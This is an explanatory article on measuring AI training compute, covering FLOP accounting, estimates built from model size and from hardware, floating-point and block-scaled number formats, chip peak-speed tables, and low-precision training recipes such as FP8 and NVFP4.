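# Measuring AI compute when number formats and peak specifications keep changing

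## What a compute figure measures and how it is calculated

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train or run a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large body of data. Researchers, companies and governments use compute as a rough measure of an AI project's size, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable and because outsiders can often estimate it from published facts. A compute figure gives either the number of operations in a training run or the maximum number of operations per second that a manufacturer specifies for a chip.

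Makers rarely give just one speed for a chip. NVIDIA, the American company whose chips train many of the largest models, lists seven for its Rubin GPU (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI work):

| Number format | Stated speed, trillion operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 33 | not marked |
| FP32 | 130 | not marked |
| TF32 | 2,000 | dense |
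| FP16 or BF16 | 4,000 | dense |
| FP8 or FP6 | 17,500 | dense |
| NVFP4, for training | 35,000 | dense |
| NVFP4, for inference (running a finished model) | 50,000 | sparse |

The digits in most of these names give the number of bits each number takes up. BF16 is a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values than FP16, NVFP4 is NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, and TF32, despite its name, uses only 19 bits. A dense speed counts the operations the chip performs, while a sparse speed also counts those it skips because an input is zero. The speed of the same chip rises about 1,500-fold from the top row to the bottom. For a site with 40,000 of these chips, NVIDIA likewise gives 160 billion billion operations per second in BF16 and 2,000 billion billion in NVFP4 for inference.

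A forecaster who plots chip speeds by year has to choose which number format's peak speed to use for each chip. Using BF16 for one generation and NVFP4 for the next produces a jump that comes partly from the change of format. Governments have a similar problem, since export rules score chips by their peak speed and some laws attach duties to models above a set amount of training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and notes that a treaty can set its limit as a total number of operations or as a speed. In either case, the treaty's drafters would have to decide which operations count.

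### Operations and operations per second

Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers. Computers store these numbers as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in AI regulation, defines training compute as the total number of operations over the training process and warns against confusing it with the computer's performance per second.

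Multiplying a chip's peak speed in FLOP/s by its running time in seconds gives the most FLOP it can perform. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a dense BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, puts its maximum for one hour at 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A thousand H100s running for a hundred days have the same maximum as ten thousand running for ten days, about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit in FLOP treats these two projects alike, while a limit in FLOP/s could catch the larger cluster and miss the smaller one.

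The notation is easy to misread. Chip makers write "FLOPS" for a speed, while many research papers write "FLOPs" for a quantity. The petaflop/s-day sounds like a speed but is a quantity, equal to the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Neither unit specifies the number format. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a widely used database of AI models, explains in its methods guide, *Estimation*, that it applies no multiplier for format, even where operations in one format might be worth more than in another. Under this equal counting, multiplying two 4-bit numbers adds as much to the total as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. For some older models, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead of floating-point operations.

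### Why a multiply-and-add counts as two

Nearly all the arithmetic in a modern neural network is matrix multiplication. To produce one output value, the chip multiplies each input by a parameter and adds the product to a running total. Chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, although chips carry out both in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, and it would also be reasonable to count them as one.

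A chip's peak speed can be calculated without running a program, by multiplying its number of processing units, the operations each unit performs per clock cycle and the clock speed. NVIDIA's V100, a data-center chip from 2017, has 640 Tensor Cores, each of which multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third in every clock cycle. That takes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, so the whole chip performs 81,920 FLOP per cycle. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* multiplies this by 1,455 million cycles per second to get nearly 120 trillion FLOP/s. NVIDIA's own figure is 125 trillion, which implies a clock about 5 percent faster.

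Some profilers, which are programs that count a model's operations, treat a multiply-add as one FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting it as two, to match chip specifications. If an analyst takes the operation count from such a profiler and the chip's speed from a datasheet, the hardware will seem half as busy as it was.

### Counting from the model

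The most common estimate of training compute needs only the size of the model and the amount of data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set it out for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The factor of 6 follows from the arithmetic done with a single matrix of parameters when one token passes through the network.

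The network computes its prediction in the forward pass. This takes 2 operations for each parameter in the matrix, one to multiply the parameter by an input value and one to add the product to a running total.

In the backward pass, the training software calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, working from the last layer to the first. This takes two multiplications per matrix, each the same size as the one in the forward pass. One combines the error signal from the layer above with the matrix's inputs to produce a correction for every parameter. The other combines the error signal with the parameters to produce the error signal for the layer below. Each multiplication takes 2 operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4, and the forward and backward passes together take 6.

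*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers gives a training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another in the attention step. These comparisons involve no parameters, and the number of operations they need depends on the length of the text. The GPT-3 calculation ignores them because they typically made up less than 10 percent of the total. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of How To Scale Your Model, gives their ratio to the operations the formula counts. For a typical transformer, it is the text length in tokens divided by eight times the network's width (the number of values that represent each token). At a width of about 8,000,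 attention doubles the total once texts reach roughly 64,000 tokens. A model trained mostly on very long documents can therefore need far more operations than the formula gives.

The result also depends on which parameters the formula counts. An embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, holds many parameters but requires almost no arithmetic, because the computer only looks up a row. In Epoch AI's worked example for the original 2017 transformer, a layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Multiplying six by all 213 million parameters and the 7.5 billion tokens gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more. Leaving out the roughly 62 million embedding parameters lowers this to 6.8 × 10¹⁸. The two best-known papers in the field made different choices. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out for their scaling laws, while Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study counted every parameter,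 as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The difference shrinks in large models, where embeddings are a small share of the parameters.

Compute is easier to miscalculate for mixture-of-experts models. These networks contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the calculation should use the number of parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) does this for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times as high.

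Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, changes the number of operations per parameter for each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter to generate each token and 6 to train on it, for a total of 8, or 10 if a second copy of the model serves as a reference. An outsider estimating the compute would also need to know how many answers the model generated for each training question, which developers publish less often than the size of the original dataset.

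None of these calculations includes a number format. A developer who trains the same model on the same data in FP8 instead of BF16 reports the same number of FLOP, although the chips may finish much sooner.

### Counting from the hardware

When a developer does not publish the model's size or the number of tokens, analysts turn to the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

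Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, combines the two methods in one equation, in which the hardware's actual speed multiplied by the training time equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. When enough facts are public, researchers can therefore check one estimate against the other.

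Epoch AI demonstrates the hardware method on ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2020 to complete pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI wrote that the version named iGPT-L took "roughly 2500 V100-days", meaning the work of 2,500 V100 chips for a day or any equivalent combination. A day has 86,400 seconds, the V100's peak with Tensor Cores is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 0.3:

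2,500 × 86,400 s × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI also had to assume the number format, because OpenAI's announcement did not give one. It chose FP16 because a major company had trained the model in 2020. The V100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2019) lists 15.7 trillion FLOP/s for FP32, and using that speed lowers the estimate to 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one eighth of the FP16 figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites growth of about four times per year in the compute of large training runs. At that rate, compute grows eightfold in a year and a half.

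The assumption was reasonable but less certain for 2020. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is FP32 for models from before 2019 and the fastest suitable 16-bit format for large models from companies, but PyTorch, a popular programming framework, began to switch to FP16 automatically only in mid-2020. Epoch AI's older guide also advises analysts to use the chip's ordinary FP16 speed instead of its Tensor Core speed, or to lower the utilization factor, because many networks do not have the dimensions that Tensor Cores need.

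ImageGPT's compute figure can be checked against an estimate based on the model's size and training data. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, by Chen, Radford and colleagues, reports that iGPT-L has 1.36 billion parameters and was trained for one million steps of 128 images each. Each image was 1,024 tokens in one version of the model and 2,304 in another. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the first version and 2.4 × 10²¹ for the second, and attention adds less than a fifth to either. Both results are well below 8.1 × 10²¹.

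FP32 would explain the gap, since the smaller version would then have run at 32 percent utilization, close to Epoch AI's assumption. But FP16 at 4 to 9 percent utilization would also fit. The 2,500 days may cover more than one run, because Chen and colleagues tried a series of learning rates (the setting for how far each step moves the parameters). They also mention 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, so the figure in V100-days could be a conversion from other hardware. The published facts are not enough to tell which explanation is right, which is probably why Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from the model whenever it can.

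Epoch AI attaches an error range to each compute estimate in its database. The narrowest range, labeled "Confident", means a 90 percent probability that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. A wrong guess between FP32 and FP16 on a V100 can alone cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used Tensor Cores. Epoch AI estimates that these unknowns could change the result by a factor of four, and suggests a wider range.

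A hardware estimate can go wrong in three ways. The analyst may use the peak speed for the wrong number format, as may have happened with ImageGPT. The analyst may use a sparse peak for a chip that did dense work. NVIDIA's listed BF16 peak for the H100, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, assumes sparsity, and the dense peak is half that. The analyst may also misjudge utilization. Guessing 50 percent for a run that achieved 30 percent overstates the compute by two thirds.

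## Number formats and operations per second

A chip has a separate peak speed for each number format because arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data. Peak speed also depends on how much hardware designers give each format, which has changed from one chip generation to the next.

### How a format divides its bits

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits select a power of two, and the mantissa bits locate the number between that power of two and the next one up. For most numbers the value is:

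value = ± 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa)

The mantissa here is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bias is a constant that allows negative powers. More exponent bits widen the range of values, and each extra mantissa bit halves the gap between neighboring values.

| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 | 52 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
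| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

TF32 and BF16 have as many exponent bits as FP32 but fewer mantissa bits. BF16 therefore has the range of FP32 but rounds 1.003 to 1. FP16 has enough precision to represent them as different values, but its largest finite value is 65,504.

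FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) recommend E4M3 for a model's parameters and the values that pass between its layers, and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients, the error signals of the backward pass. Floating-point formats usually reserve the highest exponent for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. E4M3 uses most of the bit patterns with that exponent for ordinary values, which raises its maximum from 240 to 448.

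Software can use the same number format and still produce different results. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalog of number formats, compares what happens when software converts 1,000 to E4M3. A convention for AMD and Tenstorrent chips gives 448, while a software library associated with Google's TPUs returns "not a number", and the standard permits both results.

INT8 represents the whole numbers from −128 to 127. It has no exponent, so software multiplies its values by a scale factor to cover the range a model needs. INT8 values are evenly spaced, while FP8 values are closer together near zero. Because INT8 operations are not floating-point operations, chip makers give their speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second.

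### Rounding one value in three formats

The number 0.3 equals 1.2 × 2⁻². A format that can represent 2⁻² only has to round the 1.2.

| Format | Closest value to 0.3 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.30078 | 0.3% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0.3125 | 4% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 0.5 | 67% |

Floating-point formats store 0.3 as 1.2 × 2^−2, with the 1.2 rounded to fit the mantissa. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, so it rounds 1.2 to the nearest 1/128, which is about 1.203. E4M3 has three, so it rounds to the nearest 1/8, which is 1.25. The E4M3 bits are 0 0101 010: a positive sign, an exponent of 5 (−2 after subtracting the bias of 7) and a mantissa of two eighths. FP4's sixteen bit patterns represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so 0.3 rounds to 0.5.

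### How shared scales make 4 bits usable

*Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) points out that the largest FP4 value is only 12 times the smallest positive one. The numbers in a neural network vary far more than that, so the 4-bit formats in current chips group numbers into blocks and store a scale factor for each block. The chip then multiplies each FP4 value by its block's scale factor to recover the number.

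In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. The format belongs to the microscaling (MX) family, an open standard that *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Darvish Rouhani, Zhao et al., 2023) tested on a wide range of models. The paper's conversion procedure sets the scale from the largest number in the block. If that number is 0.7, the procedure takes the power of two just below it, 0.5, and divides it by 4, the highest power of two in FP4, to get a scale of 1/8. If the block also contains 0.3, dividing it by 1/8 gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, and the chip later reads this as 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. The error is 17 percent, compared with 67 percent without the scale, when 0.3 rounds to 0.5. The 0.7 becomes 0.75.

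NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, so each scale has to suit fewer numbers. It stores the scale in E4M3, which allows values between powers of two, and adds an FP32 scale for the whole array. If that second scale is 1, the block's scale in this example is about 0.117, which places 0.7 almost exactly on FP4's maximum of 6. The chip reads it back as 0.703. The 0.3 becomes 0.35, an error no smaller than in MXFP4. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the format keeps at least the largest number in each block, where an error would do the most damage, at nearly FP8 precision.

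The scales also take up space. *MXCode* (2026) puts storage at 4.25 bits per number for MXFP4 and 4.5 for NVFP4, though chip specifications count both as 4-bit formats.

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X both have circuits for MXFP4, as *CertiSum* (2026) notes. The MXFP4 standard defines only how to encode the numbers and what the exact mathematical result would be. Each maker chooses how precisely to keep the running total, how to round and in which order to add. Two chips with the same MXFP4 peak can therefore return slightly different answers to the same multiplication.

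### Why shorter numbers allow more operations per second

Like long multiplication by hand, a simple binary multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Only the mantissa bits count, including the leading 1 that the format does not store, because the exponents are added rather than multiplied. By this count, an FP32 multiplier needs 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, FP16 needs 121, BF16 64, E4M3 16 and FP4 4.

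Speeds rise much less steeply than this. One reason is that the chip also has to add up the products, and the adding circuits do not shrink in proportion. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores produce totals in FP32 even when the inputs have 4 bits. BF16 and FP16 also run at the same speed on NVIDIA's chips, although a BF16 multiplier needs only about half as many one-bit products.

Shorter numbers also reduce the data the chip has to move. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, which is about 1.7 trillion numbers in BF16 and twice as many in FP8. The connections inside the chip can also carry more numbers per second when the numbers are shorter, which probably explains why TF32 runs at half the speed of FP16. Both formats have ten mantissa bits and need multipliers of the same size, but a TF32 number takes up 32 bits of storage instead of 16.

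A third source of the speed-up is specialized hardware, which has little to do with the number of bits. Tensor Cores carry out many multiply-adds in one instruction, but only in the formats they were built to support. For the A100, its main AI chip before the H100, NVIDIA lists a peak FP16 speed of 78 trillion FLOP/s on the ordinary processing units and 312 trillion on the Tensor Cores. For BF16, the figures are 39 and 312 trillion. The Tensor Cores are thus four or eight times faster in the same format, so much of the difference between a chip's FP32 speed on ordinary units and its BF16 speed on Tensor Cores comes from the change of hardware.

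### Peak speeds by chip and format

The table gives dense peaks in trillions of operations per second. The FP64 and FP32 figures are for the ordinary units, and all others are for the Tensor Cores. A dash means NVIDIA lists no speed for the format.

| Format | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 9.7 | 34 | 1.4 | 33 |
| FP32 | 19.5 | 67 | 83 | 130 |
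| TF32 | 156 | 495 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | – | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| INT8 | 624 | 1,979 | 167 | 250 |
| NVFP4 | – | – | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| INT4 | 1,248 | – | – | – |

The Blackwell Ultra column is calculated from NVIDIA's figures for a rack of 72 chips. For BF16, the rack's peak is 360,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 5,000 trillion per chip, but this is a sparse peak. The dense peak is half that, 2,500 trillion per chip. NVIDIA's web page does not make this clear, but a reseller's copy of the specifications, OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, keeps the footnote that Tensor Core speeds assume sparsity unless marked otherwise.

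Speed depends on more than the number of bits, so halving the bits brings different gains on different chips. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed of the H100 and Blackwell Ultra but multiplies Rubin's by about 4.4. Going from 8 to 4 bits triples the speed of Blackwell Ultra and doubles Rubin's. An analyst who knew only Rubin's BF16 speed and assumed a doubling at each step would estimate 16,000 trillion FLOP/s for NVFP4, less than half the actual figure.

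The change from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra shows most clearly that these ratios are design choices. NVIDIA's rack figures for the original Blackwell imply dense peaks of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, 5,000 in FP8 and 10,000 in NVFP4. Blackwell Ultra has the same BF16 and FP8 speeds but is 50% faster in NVFP4, at 15,000. Fewer bits can also bring no gain in speed, since both Blackwell Ultra and Rubin run FP6 at exactly the speed of FP8.

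### How INT8 lost its place

As NVIDIA increased 4-bit speed, it reduced the speed of some other formats. The original Blackwell ran INT8 as fast as FP8, at 5,000 trillion operations per second. Blackwell Ultra runs INT8 at about 167 trillion, a thirtieth as fast. FP64 fell from 40 trillion to 1.4 trillion between the same two chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. A chip has limited area and power, and few AI models need FP64.

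Rubin brought FP64 speed back to roughly the level of the H100 but left INT8 slow. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin's INT8 speed as 250 TOPS, one seventieth of its FP8 speed and well under half of the A100's INT8 speed in 2020. A trend line based on INT8 would show AI chips getting slower. INT4 declined even sooner, with a speed listed for the A100 but none for the H100.

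INT8 was once a common format for running trained models, but FP8 has largely replaced it. Micikevicius and colleagues converted models trained in 16-bit formats to both INT8 and FP8. BERT Base, a small language model, scored 88.2 on a reading-comprehension test in its original format, 88.1 in the FP8 format E4M3, and 76.9 in INT8. The larger BERT lost only about one point in INT8, so the loss varied by model. Developers can also train models in FP8 and then run them without conversion.

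A chip's published specifications can change after it is announced. NVIDIA's current table for Rubin has no row for INT8, but an earlier version, which Wccftech reproduced, does. The earlier version also lists a separate FP64 speed for matrix multiplication of 200 trillion FLOP/s, six times the plain FP64 figure of 33 trillion. Someone looking up Rubin's FP64 speed could find either number, depending on which version they read.

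### Huawei's formats

Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, has moved in the same direction. A table from Tom's Hardware lists INT8 among the formats of the generation before the Ascend 950, but not for the 950 and its planned successors, which support FP8, MXFP8 and MXFP4. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) gave the Ascend 950's speed as 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 2,000 trillion in MXFP4.

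The 950 also runs HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, at the same speed as FP8. Xu described its precision as close to FP16's. This cannot be literally true, because 8 bits can distinguish at most 256 values and FP16 has more than 60,000, so the claim makes more sense as one about how well models work in the format. Huawei plans to add a 4-bit counterpart, HiF4, with the Ascend 960. Anyone who organizes an export rule or database around standard formats has to decide where to put such formats, and cannot tell from their names alone how they divide their bits.

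The switch to FP8 makes it hard to compare the Ascend 950 with its predecessor, the 910C. Xu credited a system of 384 910C chips with up to 300,000 trillion FLOP/s, or about 780 trillion per chip, without naming the format. The 910C does not support FP8, so this is presumably a 16-bit speed. The 950's FP8 speed of 1,000 trillion is 28 percent higher. But if the 950 runs 16-bit formats at half its FP8 speed, as the H100 does, its 16-bit speed is 500 trillion, which is lower than the 910C's. A drop is plausible because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei gave the 950 less area for logic circuits than the 910C.

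Estimates of Huawei's total capacity have to combine the two generations of chips. More than 1,000 "supernodes" (clusters of 910C chips that work as one computer) were in place by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Adding their 16-bit speeds to the FP8 speeds of newer chips would give a total that doesn't measure capacity in either format.

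### Mixed precision

A developer who trains a model "in FP8" or "in NVFP4" uses that format for the large matrix multiplications and longer formats for steps where rounding errors would do more harm. This practice is called mixed precision.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a training step that begins with a master copy of the parameters in FP32. The software converts the parameters and the inputs of each layer to NVFP4, and the Tensor Cores multiply them and produce results in BF16 or FP32. The comparison of tokens in the attention step, the embeddings, and the operations that keep values within a stable range all stay in BF16 or FP32. The two multiplications of the backward pass also take NVFP4 inputs. The software then adds up the corrections in FP32 and applies them to the master copy.

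The master copy needs FP32 because a single correction is usually tiny. Suppose a parameter equals 1 and each step should raise it by 0.001. The next BF16 value above 1 is 1.0078, so a BF16 copy would round every result back to 1. After a thousand steps it would still be 1, while an FP32 copy would be at about 2.

Some of the large matrix multiplications also stay out of the short format. NVIDIA found that training failed when it used FP4 for every linear layer (the layers that multiply by a matrix of parameters). For a model with 12 billion parameters it kept 16 percent of these layers in BF16. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a similar mixture for a larger model, which it trained on 25 trillion tokens:

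| Part of the model | Format |
|---|---|
| Most linear layers | NVFP4 |
| Final 15 percent of the network | BF16 |
| Matrices that feed the attention step | BF16 |
| Embeddings | BF16 |
| Output of the Mamba layers, which largely replace attention | MXFP8 |

The Mamba outputs are in MXFP8 because NVFP4 rounded too many of their small values to zero in earlier tests. For the even larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA kept 16 of the 108 layers in higher precision, along with mostly the same exceptions.

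A small share of longer numbers can take up most of the running time. Suppose that 84 percent of a run's operations use NVFP4 and 16 percent use BF16, and that a Rubin chip performs both at its dense peak. The average speed is then:

1 ÷ (0.84 / 35,000 + 0.16 / 4,000) = 15,625 trillion FLOP/s

This is less than half the NVFP4 peak, and the BF16 operations take 62 percent of the time. The same split between FP8 and BF16 on an H100 would reach 86 percent of the FP8 peak, because the H100's speeds in those two formats are closer together. To estimate training compute from Rubin chips, an analyst therefore needs to know how the developer divided the work between formats. In this example, using the NVFP4 peak for the whole run would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.2, before allowing for idle hardware.

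The mix of number formats can also change during a training run. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained its small language model in NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens, then in BF16 for the rest of a 6-trillion-token schedule. During the NVFP4 stage, the model's parameters stayed in BF16 and their master copy in FP32. Training in NVFP4 ran only about 20 percent faster than in BF16, although Blackwell Tensor Cores are four to six times as fast in NVFP4.

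Finished models also mix formats. When NVIDIA measured the speed of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for comparison with Nemotron 3 Super, it stored the parameters in MXFP4 and the values passing between layers in MXFP8. Each multiplication combines a 4-bit number with an 8-bit one, so a rule that assigns an operation a single bit length has to specify which length to use.

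## How much training a low-precision operation buys

Two training runs with the same number of operations can produce models of different quality if one uses a shorter number format, because rounding errors make each training step less accurate. Researchers compare such models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. If they train the same model in both formats and record how many operations each run needs to reach the same loss, they get an exchange rate:

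exchange rate = operations needed in the longer format ÷ operations needed in the shorter format

Suppose a model reaches a certain loss after 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP in BF16 and after 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP in a 4-bit format. Each 4-bit operation is then worth 0.8 BF16 operations. Counting all operations equally sets this value at 1 for every format. Weighting operations by bit width, as US export rules do to score chips, in effect sets it at 0.5 for an 8-bit operation and 0.25 for a 4-bit one, relative to a 16-bit operation.

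A format with a rate below 1 can still save time if the chip performs its operations fast enough. The speed-up has to be larger than one divided by the rate, so at a rate of 0.8, the 4-bit run has to be more than 1.25 times as fast. The 20 percent speed-up that *Dory1.0-4B* got from NVFP4 would save time only at a rate above 0.83.

### The precision scaling law of 2024

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and the number of bits it trains in. They started from the formula of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

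loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to real training runs, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. Kumar and colleagues replaced N with a smaller number, the effective parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

P is the number of bits, and γ describes how sensitive the model is to rounding. The formula has a third power because rounding affects three parts of the computation: the parameters, the values passed between layers, and the values stored by the attention step for later tokens. Each part has its own γ, and the simplified formula above uses their average.

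To fit the constants, the team trained 465 small models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded one or more of the three parts to integers with as few as 3 bits, but only in the forward pass.

The team then asked which number of bits gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, assuming that compute is proportional to N × D × P. The table shows how this works for γ = 4, a round value chosen for illustration.

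| Bits | Share of parameters that stays effective | Effective parameters × tokens at equal cost (16-bit = 1) | Worth of one operation (16-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.07 | 0.27 |

Going from 16 to 8 bits makes each operation less useful but halves the hardware resources it needs, so the developer gets more training from the same resources. Going from 8 to 4 bits halves the resources again but loses more than half of the effective parameters. With this γ, the optimum is 7.6 bits. Kumar and colleagues found an optimum of 7 to 8 bits for their own fit. They concluded that 16-bit training uses more bits than it needs, while training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

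In this formula, the best number of bits is the same for every budget, because a larger budget raises the third column by the same factor in every row. If the developer fixes the model's size in advance, the best number of bits rises slowly with the amount of training data.

As a check, the team trained models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters in floating-point formats from FP4 to FP32, and the best results again came at around 7 to 8 bits. They cautioned that the constants came from small experiments with integer formats, that they had measured loss rather than performance on tasks, and that halving the bits usually less than doubles the speed. Later experiments supported the forecast for 8 bits but found the one for 4 bits too pessimistic. Researchers now dispute whether the best precision is independent of the compute budget.

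### FP8 in a large training run

A month after Kumar and colleagues' paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes how the company trained V3 in FP8. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no large open-source model had been trained in FP8 before.

DeepSeek used FP8 for the matrix multiplications of the linear layers in the forward and backward passes. It kept the embeddings, the output layer, the attention step and the selection of experts in BF16 or FP32. As in the MX formats, each block of numbers had its own scale. A block held 128 activations (the values passed between layers) or 128 × 128 parameters. These scales cover much of the range that the exponent bits would otherwise provide, so DeepSeek could use E4M3 for all its FP8 values, even the gradients, for which Micikevicius and colleagues had recommended E5M2.

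DeepSeek also had a problem with its chips, NVIDIA H800s, which are related to the H100. When their Tensor Cores multiply FP8 numbers and add up the products, they keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test that added up 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2 percent. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial total to the chip's ordinary units after every 128 products and continued adding in FP32. A chip's peak specification doesn't include the precision of the running total, but that precision affects how useful an FP8 operation is for training.

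DeepSeek compared this recipe with BF16 by training models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens each. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss, a difference DeepSeek considered no larger than the random variation between training runs. DeepSeek trained the final model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about fifteen times as many as in the comparison.

### The first 4-bit recipes

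*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can be trained with all its linear-layer multiplications in 4 bits, using the MXFP4 format in both the forward and backward passes. Its revised scaling law treats the two passes separately. Rounding in the forward pass reduces the number of effective parameters, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the number of effective tokens. As an invented example, if a format keeps 70 percent of the parameters and 90 percent of the tokens effective, a developer needs 1/0.7 times the parameters and 1/0.9 times the tokens to compensate, so the exchange rate is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

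Castro and colleagues fitted their law to models of 30 to 200 million parameters and assumed that FP4 runs twice as fast as FP8. From this they concluded that FP4 would have been the better choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Those models are far larger than the ones used for the fit, although the team also trained a model of about 7 billion parameters to check that training stayed stable.

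NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* tested 4-bit training at a much larger scale. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. Besides keeping some layers in BF16, its recipe has three parts that limit the damage from rounding:

- Stochastic rounding of gradients. FP4 cannot represent 2.4, and ordinary rounding always turns it into 2. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 in 40 percent of cases, so the average over many steps is correct.
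- Mixing values before rounding. A Hadamard transform spreads an unusually large value over a group of 16, and the matrix multiplication cancels the transform afterwards.
- Square blocks for parameters. The backward pass reads each parameter matrix in the other direction, and 16 × 16 blocks ensure that it uses the same rounded values as the forward pass.

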